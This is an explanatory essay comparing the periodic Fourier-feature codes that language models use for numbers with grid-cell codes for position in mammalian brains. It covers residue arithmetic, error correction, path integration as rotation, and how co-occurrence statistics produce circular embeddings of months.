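# Periodic codes for number and space in neural networks and brains

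## What a periodic code is and what convergence would mean

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. They also learn a way of storing numbers during training, rather than having one programmed in, and it is partly circular. As the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 go by, activity inside the model moves around several circles at once, returning to its starting point after 2 steps on one circle, 5 on another and 10 on another. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, reported those periods in the number vocabularies of many different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the whole arrangement as a kind of helix.

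Mammals also have a repeating code, which represents place. The entorhinal cortex, a brain region that supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, contains neurons called grid cells. Each one fires at many separate spots in an environment, and the spots form an evenly spaced hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists have known about grid cells since 2005.

The similarity suggests that two very different learners may have independently reached the same solution. However, "convergence" can refer to several claims of very different strength, and the two findings concern different quantities. The comparison is between how a model represents numbers and how an animal's brain represents position. So far as anyone has found, the brain's code for number is not periodic, since a number-tuned neuron responds most to one preferred number and less to numbers further from it.

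### Numbers on clock dials

A periodic code is a representation in which activity repeats as the represented quantity increases, and its period, T, is the distance after which it repeats. Picture a clock dial with T evenly spaced marks and one hand. The hand starts at the top for zero and moves on by one mark whenever the number goes up by one. The mark it points to is the residue, written n mod T: the remainder from dividing n by T, so that 47 mod 10 is 7. The angle of the hand, 360 × (n mod T) / T degrees, is the phase. On dials with the four periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark settled on, 47 looks like this:

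| Period T | 47 mod T | Phase | Numbers that share this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 1, 3, 5, 7, … |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 7, 17, 27, 37, … |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | 47, 147, 247, … |

The period-10 dial repeats information that the period-2 and period-5 dials already give together. For example, 47 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 7 is the only digit that fits both. But the dials differ in which changes they make easy to see. The step from 47 to 48 turns the period-100 hand by 3.6 degrees, which a little noise would hide, while it turns the period-2 hand by 180 degrees. On any one dial, a given step turns the hand by the same angle wherever the hand starts. Adding 3 turns the period-10 hand by 108 degrees, whether the starting number is 47 or 4.

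Kantamneni and Tegmark found the short periods surprising at first but sensible on reflection, because the last digit repeats every ten numbers and odd and even numbers alternate. They were more cautious about waves with long periods, and kept the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

Dials alone have an awkward property. On the period-100 dial, 0 and 99 are neighbours, 3.6 degrees apart, though they are as different in size as two numbers below a hundred can be. A linear component, meaning a direction along which activity grows steadily with the number, pulls them apart. One dial plus one line makes an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase on which the number climbs as it goes round. Several dials sharing one line make what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix:

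helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

B(a) is a list of 2k + 1 values, one for the line and a cosine and a sine for each of the k dials. C is a matrix, estimated from the model, that maps those values into the model's much larger activation space. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the list for 47 is, to two decimals, [47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98, 0.19]. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so that pair only distinguishes even numbers from odd ones. Each cosine and sine pair is called a Fourier feature, as is the pair of directions in activation space that carries it.

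### Lines and single peaks

A plain number line has no periodic components, only an ordered, one-dimensional magnitude that is often compressed for large numbers. This makes it easy to tell which of two numbers is bigger but very hard to tell whether a number is odd, because odd and even numbers alternate along the line and no single cut separates them. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, a theoretical paper on memory, He and Wu (2026) argue that the brain estimates a quantity by reading a graded magnitude like this one, with errors proportional to the number.

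Another option is a row of single-peaked cells, each active for only one range of values. Number-tuned neurons work this way, and so does at least one count inside a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, which it needs to break lines at the right width. They found ten features, meaning directions in the model's activity that each respond to a recognisable property. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widened as the count rose. They argue that a single dimension would be too few to keep neighbouring counts distinct, and that a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful. The model instead represents the count along a curve that winds through about six dimensions.

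The curve looks like a helix when plotted in three of those dimensions, but it is not a periodic code in the sense above. Each feature has one main peak, and the faint rebounds further along the curve, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, result from fitting many distinct values into few dimensions. A coiled shape is therefore weak evidence of a periodic code until someone checks whether the activity repeats.

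### What researchers measure

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or short numbers. It then assigns each token an initial vector, called an embedding. The model's layers read from and add to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Claims about number codes may concern the embedding or the residual stream, and what is true of the embedding of "47" may not hold for the residual stream twenty layers later, where the model may be working on a sum.

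To find periods, researchers line up the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and compute how strongly they oscillate at each frequency. The result is a Fourier spectrum. For N numbers with embeddings e(n), Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, define the component at frequency ν as

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to N − 1,

and its power as the squared length of that vector. A Fourier spike at period T is a peak in the power at ν = 1/T compared with neighbouring frequencies.

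A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as n mod 10, from a model's activity. Success shows little more than that the information is present in an easily readable form. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count almost perfectly with a linear regression (R² of 0.985), although the model does not represent the count along a single line. A causal intervention goes further by changing internal activity and testing whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, one could run a model on "47 + 5", replace its activity at the first number with the activity it has for 48, and check whether the answer changes from 52 to 53.

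In the brain, the first of the relevant cell types to be discovered was the place cell, a hippocampal neuron that typically fires in one or a few places in an environment. Grid cells come in modules, and all the cells in a module share one spacing and one orientation and differ only by a shift. The theory paper *Locations in the Neocortex* describes a module's activity as a bump that moves across a small rhombus-shaped tile as the animal moves. The bump's position on the tile is the module's phase, so a module is like a two-dimensional dial. He and Wu describe it as two rings, one for each of two directions of the lattice. A single module's phase is ambiguous because many locations share it, but the brain has several modules with different spacings.

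Most accounts connect this arrangement with path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of two decades of theory, explains the connection by comparing codes. With place cells, the active cell and the step taken determine the next cell, but every position needs its own cell. Cells with many irregularly scattered fields can distinguish far more positions, but their update rule must handle each combination of active cells separately. Within a grid module, the rule is simple again because a step north always passes activity to the cell whose lattice lies one step north, whichever field the animal is in. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, accepts that path integration gives the lattice its regular spacing, but doubts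 that grid cells do all of the integrating.

Adding 3 turns a number dial by a fixed angle, and walking a given distance shifts a grid module's phase by a fixed amount. In both cases a code made of cycles turns addition into rotation, which is the best reason to take the comparison with language models seriously.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who says that two systems have converged on a periodic code may mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

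1. The same periods appear. Both systems show Fourier spikes at, say, 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues call this spectral convergence.
2. The same geometry appears. Both systems arrange numbers so that a linear probe can read the residue, which Fu and colleagues call geometric convergence.
3. Both systems use the code in computation, so that an intervention on it changes the output as predicted.
4. The same pressure produced the code in each case, some shared demand that made it worth learning.

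Two networks can share periods without sharing geometry. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network, that had clear spikes at the shared periods, but a linear probe could not read residues from it. Finding a geometry in a model also doesn't show that the model computes with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model places the months on a circle, but it calculates the answer with its periodic codes for ordinary numbers, which have periods 2, 5 and 10. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places around the circle of months.

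The ranking breaks down somewhat at the top, because a common cause can produce the weak kinds of similarity even if the models don't use the code. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, in which people write numbers in base ten and use some numbers more often than others. Fu and colleagues found the familiar spikes even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Two models that both show a spike at 10 may therefore have learned it from the same pattern in their training text.

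Fu and colleagues nevertheless speak of convergent evolution, which in biology means that unrelated lineages develop similar traits under similar pressures, as vertebrates and cephalopods did with eyes. In their analogy, the training data and the way a model splits text into tokens are the environment. The term is fair, but the models are less independent of one another than the two lineages of eyes are. Light exists independently of the animals that see it, whereas decimal notation is a human convention that every model trained on human text learns from that text. If this convention causes the code, a model trained on other material might not have the code at all.

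Grid cells matter to the argument because rats don't learn their lattices from text, so shared training data can't explain a similarity between a brain and a model. But comparing the two makes the other claims harder to state. Grid spacings are distances on a floor and the models' periods are counts, so they can't literally be the same. The two codes could still share a more abstract structure, in which several cycles of different lengths all turn together when the quantity changes. The pressures that specialists propose to explain the codes don't obviously match either. For grid cells, Dorrell and Whittington name path integration together with an accurate and biologically efficient code for position. For number embeddings, Fu and colleagues point to text and tokens. One requirement proposed by He and Wu could apply to both, which is that a learner's rule should keep working for inputs longer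 than any it has met. They derive a memory made of cycles from this requirement. So far, their theory is supported by simulations, and its link to the brain rests on reinterpreting earlier recordings.

### The universality claim

The idea that separate networks learn the same things is older than the work on numbers. Its best-known statement in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images. The last of its three "speculative claims" was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them.) *Zoom In* offered evidence it called anecdotal: several image networks of different design had detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture.

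They also wrote that better evidence would have to show that the same feature forms in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours. Finding correlated features would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same pictures and still be different features. They speculated that if an artificial network led researchers to a feature nobody had known of in biology, and the researchers then found it in brains, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

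Whether universality holds matters to anyone who audits models by examining their internals to judge how they will behave. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new network. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Auditors constantly face new models and can study few of them for long, so a catalogue that applied to each new model would save most of the work.

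How much of what we learn from one model carries over to another depends on which kind of convergence holds. If the spikes match, an auditor would know where to look in an unfamiliar model. If the geometry matches, the auditor could use a probe to read off a residue there, though the model might not use that information, as Llama doesn't use its circle of months when it adds. The auditor could predict the model's behavior from that reading only if the model uses the code. To expect the code in a model that has different training data or writes its numbers differently, the auditor needs to know what caused it in the models already studied.

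## Why a periodic code can be useful: range, error and movement

Several dials with different periods can together distinguish numbers over a much longer range than one dial, which gives the same reading for numbers a whole period apart. Three dials with 3, 4 and 5 marks need 12 cells if each mark has a cell that is active when the hand points to it. The number 17 has the reading (2, 1, 2), its remainders when divided by 3, 4 and 5, and no other number from 0 to 59 has that reading. The 12 cells can therefore distinguish 60 numbers, whereas they would cover only 12 if each cell stood for one number.

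In general, the number of cells is the sum of the periods, and the number of distinct readings is their least common multiple, a count that *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* applies to grid modules. The Chinese remainder theorem covers the best case, in which no two periods share a factor and the least common multiple is the product of all the periods, here 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. When periods share factors, some combinations never occur. The four periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark settled on for language models, 2, 5, 10 and 100, have a least common multiple of 100, so they distinguish no more numbers than the period-100 dial does alone. If the short periods help a model, they must do so for some reason other than range.

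### Adding without carrying

Engineers call this scheme a residue number system, and they have built hardware on it because it speeds up repeated addition and multiplication. To add 6, whose reading is (0, 2, 1), to 17, add the readings dial by dial:

(2, 1, 2) + (0, 2, 1) = (2, 3, 3)

This is the reading for 23. On paper, 17 + 6 requires carrying a one from the ones column to the tens. The dials need no carrying, because a hand that passes its last mark starts again from zero without changing the other dials. Multiplication works the same way. The reading for 7 is (1, 3, 2), and multiplying it by the reading for 6 gives (0, 6, 2), which wraps round to (0, 2, 2), the reading for 42. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) proposes a way to carry out both operations on long vectors, inspired by earlier work on grid cells.

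Residues are bad for comparing sizes, though. Nothing about (2, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 2) makes it obvious which number is larger. They are also sensitive to small errors. To turn a reading (a, b, c) back into a number, compute

n = (40a + 45b + 36c) mod 60

Adding a multiplier moves one dial by one mark and leaves the others where they were. For example, 36 is divisible by 3 and by 4 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. So if the last hand slips by one mark, the number changes by 36, and the sum (2, 3, 3), which decodes as 23, becomes (2, 3, 4), which decodes as 59. A slip on the first dial changes the number by 40. A residue code has no equivalent of the ones digit in decimal notation, where a slip of one does little harm.

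### Grid cells as a residue code

Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, argued that grid modules form a code of this kind, with their spacings as the periods and their phases as the residues. They wanted to explain how grid cells could mark a rat's location when their firing repeats over distances much shorter than the rat's range. Rats forage over distances of 100 metres to a kilometre, but the spacings that neuroscientists had measured by then ran from about 30 to 70 centimetres, and extrapolation gave a maximum of 1 to 10 metres.

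The Chinese remainder theorem doesn't apply directly to grid modules, because it assumes whole-number periods and exact readings, and they have neither. In an example from Fiete and colleagues, with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, the exact phases don't repeat for more than 23 metres. But after only 108 cm all three are back within 1 cm of where they started, so if the phases are only accurate to 1 cm, the two places are indistinguishable. No formula gives the range under these conditions, so they found it numerically. With 12 modules whose periods were evenly spaced from 30 to 74 cm, and each phase readable to a fifth of its period, the combinations of phases stayed distinct for about 2 km at a resolution of 6 cm.

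They estimated that covering 2 km in both directions would take about 50,000 neurons, even with a thousand cells active for each phase. The same coverage would take about ten billion idealised place cells with one field each, while a rat's hippocampus has about a million neurons. The calculation was for one dimension, and they expected, but did not prove, that the range would grow similarly in two. It also assumes that a lattice keeps its spacing over long distances, but the recordings available in 2008 came from small enclosures.

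The range of a periodic code gives a functional reason to divide cells into modules. Adding cells to an existing module makes its phase more precise, but the range then grows only as a power of that precision. If the extra cells instead form a new module with its own period, they multiply the range, so range grows exponentially with the number of modules. The modules can also have similar periods, whereas a six-digit decimal code needs one digit that changes 100,000 times more slowly than another. A brain using such a decimal code would need circuits whose properties varied by the same factor. Because residues need no carrying, each module can add the animal's latest movement to its own phase without any signal from the other modules.

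Sizes are still hard to compare. With periods of 17, 18 and 19, the phases (16, 16, 16) and (16, 17, 18) look alike, but they stand for positions 16 and 5,813. Fiete and colleagues concluded that a simple linear readout could not compute long distances from grid cells, and that an animal able to head straight home over such distances would need a separate network to convert the phases.

### How unused range corrects errors

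The large jumps that small errors cause can help reveal those errors if the animal uses only part of the range. Suppose the dials with periods 3, 4 and 5 record only the numbers from 0 to 11, so any two dials are enough to identify a number. The reading for 7 is (1, 3, 2). If the last hand slips by one mark, the reading becomes (1, 3, 3), which decodes as 43. This is outside the permitted range, so there must be an error. But it isn't clear which dial is wrong. Ignoring the last dial gives 7, while ignoring the first gives 3, which is also permitted.

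With a fourth dial, the code can correct a slip on any one dial exactly. Fiete and colleagues use periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22 to record positions from 0 to 250, and any two of these dials are enough to identify a position. If one dial slips, the other three still give a position in that range, but any three that include the faulty dial do not.

Real phases are continuous and all of them are noisy. Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) treat this noise geometrically in the *Supporting Information* to their paper on grid cells as an error-correcting code. The phases of N modules can be represented as a single point in an N-dimensional box. As the animal walks in a straight line, the point crosses the box, leaves through one face and re-enters through the opposite one, so a long walk fills the box with parallel line segments. Noise pushes the point off its segment. If the push is less than half the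 gap to the neighbouring segment, a decoder can move the point back to the nearest segment, leaving only a small error along it. A larger push puts the point nearer to another segment, and the estimated position jumps. Using less of the range means fewer segments and wider gaps. Sreenivasan and Fiete calculate that the gaps widen roughly with the square root of the number of modules, even if the range in use grows exponentially as modules are added.

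They compared this code with a classical population code, in which the same number of neurons each have a single peak within the range. They measured Fisher information, which sets a limit on how precisely an ideal observer can estimate position from noisy activity. If the tuning curves are as wide relative to the period in the grid code as they are relative to the range in the classical code, the grid code has (range / period)² times as much information. When the range is a hundred times the typical period, this is ten thousand times the information, which corresponds to errors a hundred times smaller. The actual gain is somewhat lower, because the grid code gives up some local precision to prevent the large jumps.

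This comparison leaves out the neurons that decode the grid phases. Sreenivasan and Fiete's model has one such neuron for each location, so a long range requires very many of them. When they gave the classical code the same number of extra neurons, the grid code's advantage was no longer exponential, but it was still large. For a range of 300 metres and realistic module sizes, they estimated the grid code's errors at a fortieth to a fiftieth of the classical code's, compared with about a hundredth before this correction. They argue that the correction is too harsh because the decoding neurons also apply prior expectations about where the animal can be, which would benefit either code. That is reasonable, but it means the claim of an exponential advantage depends on how one counts the decoding neurons.

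Any code that combines phases also needs the modules to stay coordinated. If one module drifts while the others don't, their phases no longer correspond to a single place. In *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated from external sensory cues*, Waaga, Agmon and colleagues (2022) recorded hundreds of grid cells in animals foraging in light and in darkness, and found that the modules stayed coordinated in darkness.

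### The coarse-to-fine reading

Other theories propose a coarse-to-fine code, in which the largest module covers the whole environment without repeating and each smaller one narrows down the position further. These theories don't use the enormous range. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, give the example of an animal on an 8-metre track that needs to know its position to the nearest metre. This would take eight place cells. A coarse-to-fine code needs only six cells, arranged as in binary notation: three pairs, with periods of 8, 4 and 2 metres. The first pair distinguishes the left half of the track from the right, the second distinguishes the halves of each half, and the third halves those again.

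Halving is not quite the best choice. Suppose each period is r times the next one down, and that the animal must distinguish R locations. Each module then needs a number of cells proportional to r, and there must be log R / log r modules, so the total number of cells is proportional to

r · log R / log r

The number of cells needed is proportional to r/ln r, where r is the ratio between the scales of successive modules. It is smallest when r equals e, about 2.72. On a plane, each module has to cover an area, so the numerator becomes r² and the best ratio falls to √e, about 1.65. These figures assume that the decoder uses only the most active cell in each module. For a decoder that pools all the noisy cells, Wei and colleagues find a best ratio of about 2.3 in one dimension, and across realistic cases in two dimensions they predict a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7.

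The limit on r comes from ambiguity. If a module's period is shorter than the uncertainty left over from the coarser modules, the animal could be in any of several of its fields. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*, in the number of neurons, give this as a rule for choosing periods:

next period = C × current period / √J

Here J is the Fisher information of a module with a period of 1, so 1/√J is the typical error as a fraction of the period, and C is a safety factor. In simulations by Mathis and colleagues with C = 20, each added module reduced the error about as much as the theory predicted. With C = 1, the added modules didn't help, even though the Fisher information kept rising, because the errors of the first module were larger than the period of the next. When the rule holds, precision grows exponentially with the number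 of neurons, whereas for place cells of fixed width it grows far more slowly. Mathis and colleagues distinguish their result, which concerns how finely a code can divide a fixed range, from the result on residue codes, which concerns how far the range can extend.

According to Dorrell and Whittington, several later papers, one of them by Stemmler, Mathis and Herz, reached similar conclusions, including that a hexagonal lattice is the best lattice. In *An Efficient Coding Theory for a Dynamic Trajectory Predicts non-Uniform Allocation*, Mosheiff and colleagues (2016) considered an animal that keeps moving. They predicted that coarse modules should have far fewer cells than fine ones and that the ratio between the smallest spacings should approach √2, close to the measured average of about 1.42. In the published version, they added that the match holds only if the brain has about six modules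 or more, while experimenters had measured only three or four.

The two readings differ on what the grid system is for. On the residue reading, the range is far larger than any spacing, the spacings may all be similar, and every module contributes equally to large and small distances. Damage to a few modules should therefore harm navigation equally at every scale. On the coarse-to-fine reading, the range is about the size of the largest spacing, and the effect of damage should depend on which modules are lost, since coarse modules prevent large errors and fine ones supply detail. Wei and colleagues accept that a brain could resolve ambiguity by combining many modules with unrelated periods. They set the idea aside because neighbouring strips of the entorhinal cortex connect to matching strips of the hippocampus, so a given place cell may receive input from only a few modules. Fiete and colleagues,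 however, cite anatomical work in which part of the hippocampus receives input from across the whole entorhinal band.

The measured spacings would allow an animal to use either reading. Two periods in a ratio of 1.42 are not whole multiples of each other, so their phases keep forming new combinations well beyond the larger period. Dorrell and Whittington doubt that a constant ratio describes the data well, since other theories predict varying ratios that also fit. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* notes a further dispute over whether efficiency depends on precise tuning of the grid parameters or holds across a wide range of values.

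The periods in language models fit a coarse-to-fine code better than a residue code. The period-100 dial gives a number's rough position within a hundred, and the period-10 dial gives its position within a ten. Periods 2 and 5 also form a very small residue code for the last digit inside this scheme. This follows from the arithmetic alone and doesn't show that a model uses the dials in that order, or at all.

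### Movement as rotation

Both readings concern how well a code stores a position. Periodic codes have another attraction, which is how easily they change. On a dial of period T, let φ = 2πn/T be the angle for the number n and θ = 2πm/T the angle for a step m. The cosine and sine after the step are

cos(φ + θ) = cos φ · cos θ − sin φ · sin θ

sin(φ + θ) = sin φ · cos θ + cos φ · sin θ

On the period-5 dial, 17 is at 144 degrees (cosine −0.81, sine 0.59) and 6 is at 72 degrees (cosine 0.31, sine 0.95). The angle-addition formulas give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59 for the sum, which is the point at 216 degrees, or mark 3. This is the correct mark for 17 + 6 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

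For a fixed step, cos θ and sin θ are constants, so the new pair is a fixed linear mixture of the old pair. The same rotation matrix applies that step wherever the dial starts. This suits path integration, where the animal's own movement determines which rotation to apply. Adding two numbers that both vary is harder, because the formulas then multiply features of one number by features of the other. No linear operation on the two sets of features can do that, so a network that adds on dials needs a nonlinear step to form the products or an equivalent.

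A number line is even simpler to update, since you only add a constant. But its activity has to keep growing with the number, and neurons have a maximum firing rate. Rotation leaves the length of the vector unchanged however far the animal walks.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, describe movement in these terms. The activity of all the grid cells is a vector v(x), and a movement Δx transforms it into v(x + Δx). The transformations have to combine as the movements do, so that a step east followed by a step north has the same effect as the single diagonal step. Dorrell and Whittington discuss a strict version of this requirement, in which each movement must have one matrix that works everywhere:

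g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) · g(x), for every position x

They report that this condition forces the code to consist of a small number of Fourier features. Roughly, this is because steps can come in any order without changing where the animal ends up, so the matrices share a set of components that each step can only rotate or rescale. A component that grew or shrank with every step would explode or vanish over a long walk. This leaves components that rotate in proportion to the distance moved, which are sines and cosines.

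The condition restricts the components of the code, but it doesn't require any single cell to fire periodically across a room. Place cells arranged in a ring also satisfy it, because a single bump of activity is a sum of many sines and cosines whose peaks line up at one place.

### When place cells are the better code

Dorrell and Whittington argue against the idea that evolution or training arrives at periodic codes because they are efficient. Efficient-coding theories look for the code that best represents position under constraints such as low, non-negative firing rates, and several natural versions of this problem lead to place cells. They cite a derivation by Sengupta and colleagues in which nearby positions should have similar activity and distant positions different activity. With unlimited neurons, the best solution is a set of place cells. Deighton and colleagues later reached a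 similar conclusion using an information-theoretic measure.

Grid modules have a flaw as a pure position code. Because the cells in a module share one lattice, places one lattice period apart produce the same activity in all of them. Rotating or stretching the lattices of individual cells would usually improve the code. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* supports this with recordings from three rats, in which slight differences among the cells of one module made it possible to distinguish nearby places without any other module. The strict regularity makes more sense as an aid to path integration, because the same rule for each step can apply to every field.

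To separate the effects of these demands, Dorrell and Whittington computed the best code with and without a path integration requirement, under two kinds of objective. Under the linear objective, moving two positions further apart in the code improves the score even when they are already easy to distinguish. Under the nonlinear objective, the score stops improving once two positions are far enough apart, so the best code mainly separates pairs that are still confusable. This favours codes in which combinations of cells identify a place. They found the following results when neurons were scarce.

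| Objective | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, all four cases gave place cells. Several grid modules were therefore the best code only when there were few neurons, the objective was nonlinear and the code had to support path integration. The results in the last column are also less certain than those in the first, because Dorrell and Whittington know of only two theories that derive several modules instead of building them in, and both use the nonlinear objective that their own group proposed.

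Researchers also disagree about whether path integration explains the hexagonal lattice. Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, simulated circuits made of band cells, which fire in parallel stripes and so track movement along only one direction. With 225 neurons, the band-cell circuit tracked position about as accurately as a grid-cell circuit with 900. A grid module has to cover a two-dimensional tile, so its neuron count grows with the square of the resolution, while separate bands for two directions need only twice the one-dimensional number. Fiete and colleagues had pointed out in 2008 that separate bands would need fewer neurons, and wondered why the brain did not use them.

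Chu and colleagues argue that grid cells preserve straight-line distance. They trained a network to match distances between nearby points, with no movement involved. It developed hexagonal patterns for straight-line distance and stripes for distance measured along two perpendicular axes. On this account, the need to track movement favours a periodic code, and the need to represent distances equally in all directions makes it hexagonal. They then applied the idea to transformers that process images. These commonly mark the position of each image patch by rotating parts of its vector separately for the horizontal and vertical axes. Chu and colleagues replaced the two axes with three, set 120 degrees apart, and turned them by a different amount in each part of the network. This made the code's measure of closeness depend on direction less than an eighth as much.

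## How regularities in data produce wave patterns without a task

A learner might acquire a periodic code without needing any of its advantages, because its training data contain a regular pattern that sines and cosines summarise well. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) developed this explanation for words about time and place, such as the months, which many language models arrange in a circle. It could explain why Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months even though it doesn't use the circle to add months.

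### From word counts to a circle of months

The argument starts with an older kind of word embedding, which programs such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P(i, j) be the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text, and P(i) and P(j) the probabilities of the words on their own. Karkada and colleagues define a normalised co-occurrence:

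M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This is zero if the two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they appear together twice that often, and negative if they appear together less often than chance.

Karkada, Bahri and others had shown earlier that word2vec approximately factorises this table, M. It finds vectors whose dot products match the entries of M as closely as possible. If the vectors have only a few dimensions, the best ones come from the eigenvectors of M that have the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word. Multiplying it by M scales every value by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Each dimension of the embedding holds one eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

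Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January appears with February as often as November appears with December. This property, called translation symmetry, makes the months' part of the table circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Seven values, C(0) to C(6), then fill all 144 entries.

The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves, whatever those seven values are. Take a wave that goes through k cycles a year, with the value cos(30km°) for month m. When the table multiplies this wave, the months d places after and before m together contribute

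C(d) · [cos(30k(m + d)°) + cos(30k(m − d)°)] = 2C(d) · cos(30kd°) · cos(30km°)

Month m itself and the month opposite it also contribute multiples of cos(30km°). The result is therefore the original wave times a fixed number, which is its eigenvalue:

λ(k) = C(0) + 2 · Σ C(d) · cos(30kd°) + C(6) · cos(180k°), summed over d from 1 to 5

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and the pair traces a circle. As an illustration, let C halve with each month of distance, from 1 for a month with itself to 1/64 for months half a year apart. Leaving out the constant wave, which disappears when researchers subtract the average of the twelve vectors, the eigenvalues are:

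| Cycles per year | Period in months | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The first two dimensions of the embedding are a cosine and a sine with a period of 12 months, so they place the months on a circle in calendar order. The next two have a period of 6 months, so the months go twice around a circle about 70% as large. The derivation involves no task. The circle appears because a few strong waves are the most compact summary of which months occur together.

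Years don't wrap round, since 1700 and 2020 are opposite ends of a range. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of years falls exponentially with the distance between them, and again derived waves, though not with whole numbers of cycles. The two slowest waves form an open loop, and the faster ones add ripples to it.

### Wikipedia, Gemma and the deleted months

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Co-occurrence did fall roughly exponentially with distance for both months and years, and the embeddings had the predicted shapes. The internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, also had these shapes when a prompt placed the month or year in a short phrase.

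The exceptions occur where the text departs from the assumed symmetry, as one would expect if the symmetry produces the shape. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them that distance in time is no longer all that matters. In the word embeddings, "May" lies away from the other months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves back towards the circle over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually gets their overall size wrong.

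It also makes linear probes harder to interpret. A probe can often recover a year from a model's activity, but it could do so even if the model encoded years entirely as waves, with no number line. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and Karkada and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as the probe uses more waves.

In another test, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the original values.

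The circle survives because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a hidden variable that affects all such words. Each word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the distance between two words' peak times. The table of all seasonal words therefore has the same symmetry as the small table of months, and the same waves. Its largest eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries. An embedding that keeps just the strongest waves hardly changes.

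They checked this with a much smaller table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month-to-month co-occurrences. The circle reappeared, but when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

Researchers may edit training data to find the origin of a code, such as a code for numbers. If the code survives the deletion of the most obvious evidence, it may still come from other words in the data.

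### Why short periods need a further regularity

Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on times and places, not on counts. It applies to number lines too, but it doesn't by itself predict circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly one wave contributes to the curve C(d), and a curve that falls off smoothly with distance consists mostly of slow waves. For an exponential curve that falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a distance σ, the amplitude of a wave with period T is

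a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), where k = 2π/T

For fast waves, halving the period therefore roughly halves the amplitude. The eigenvalues for the months decline in the same way, and the wave with a period of 2 months is the weakest.

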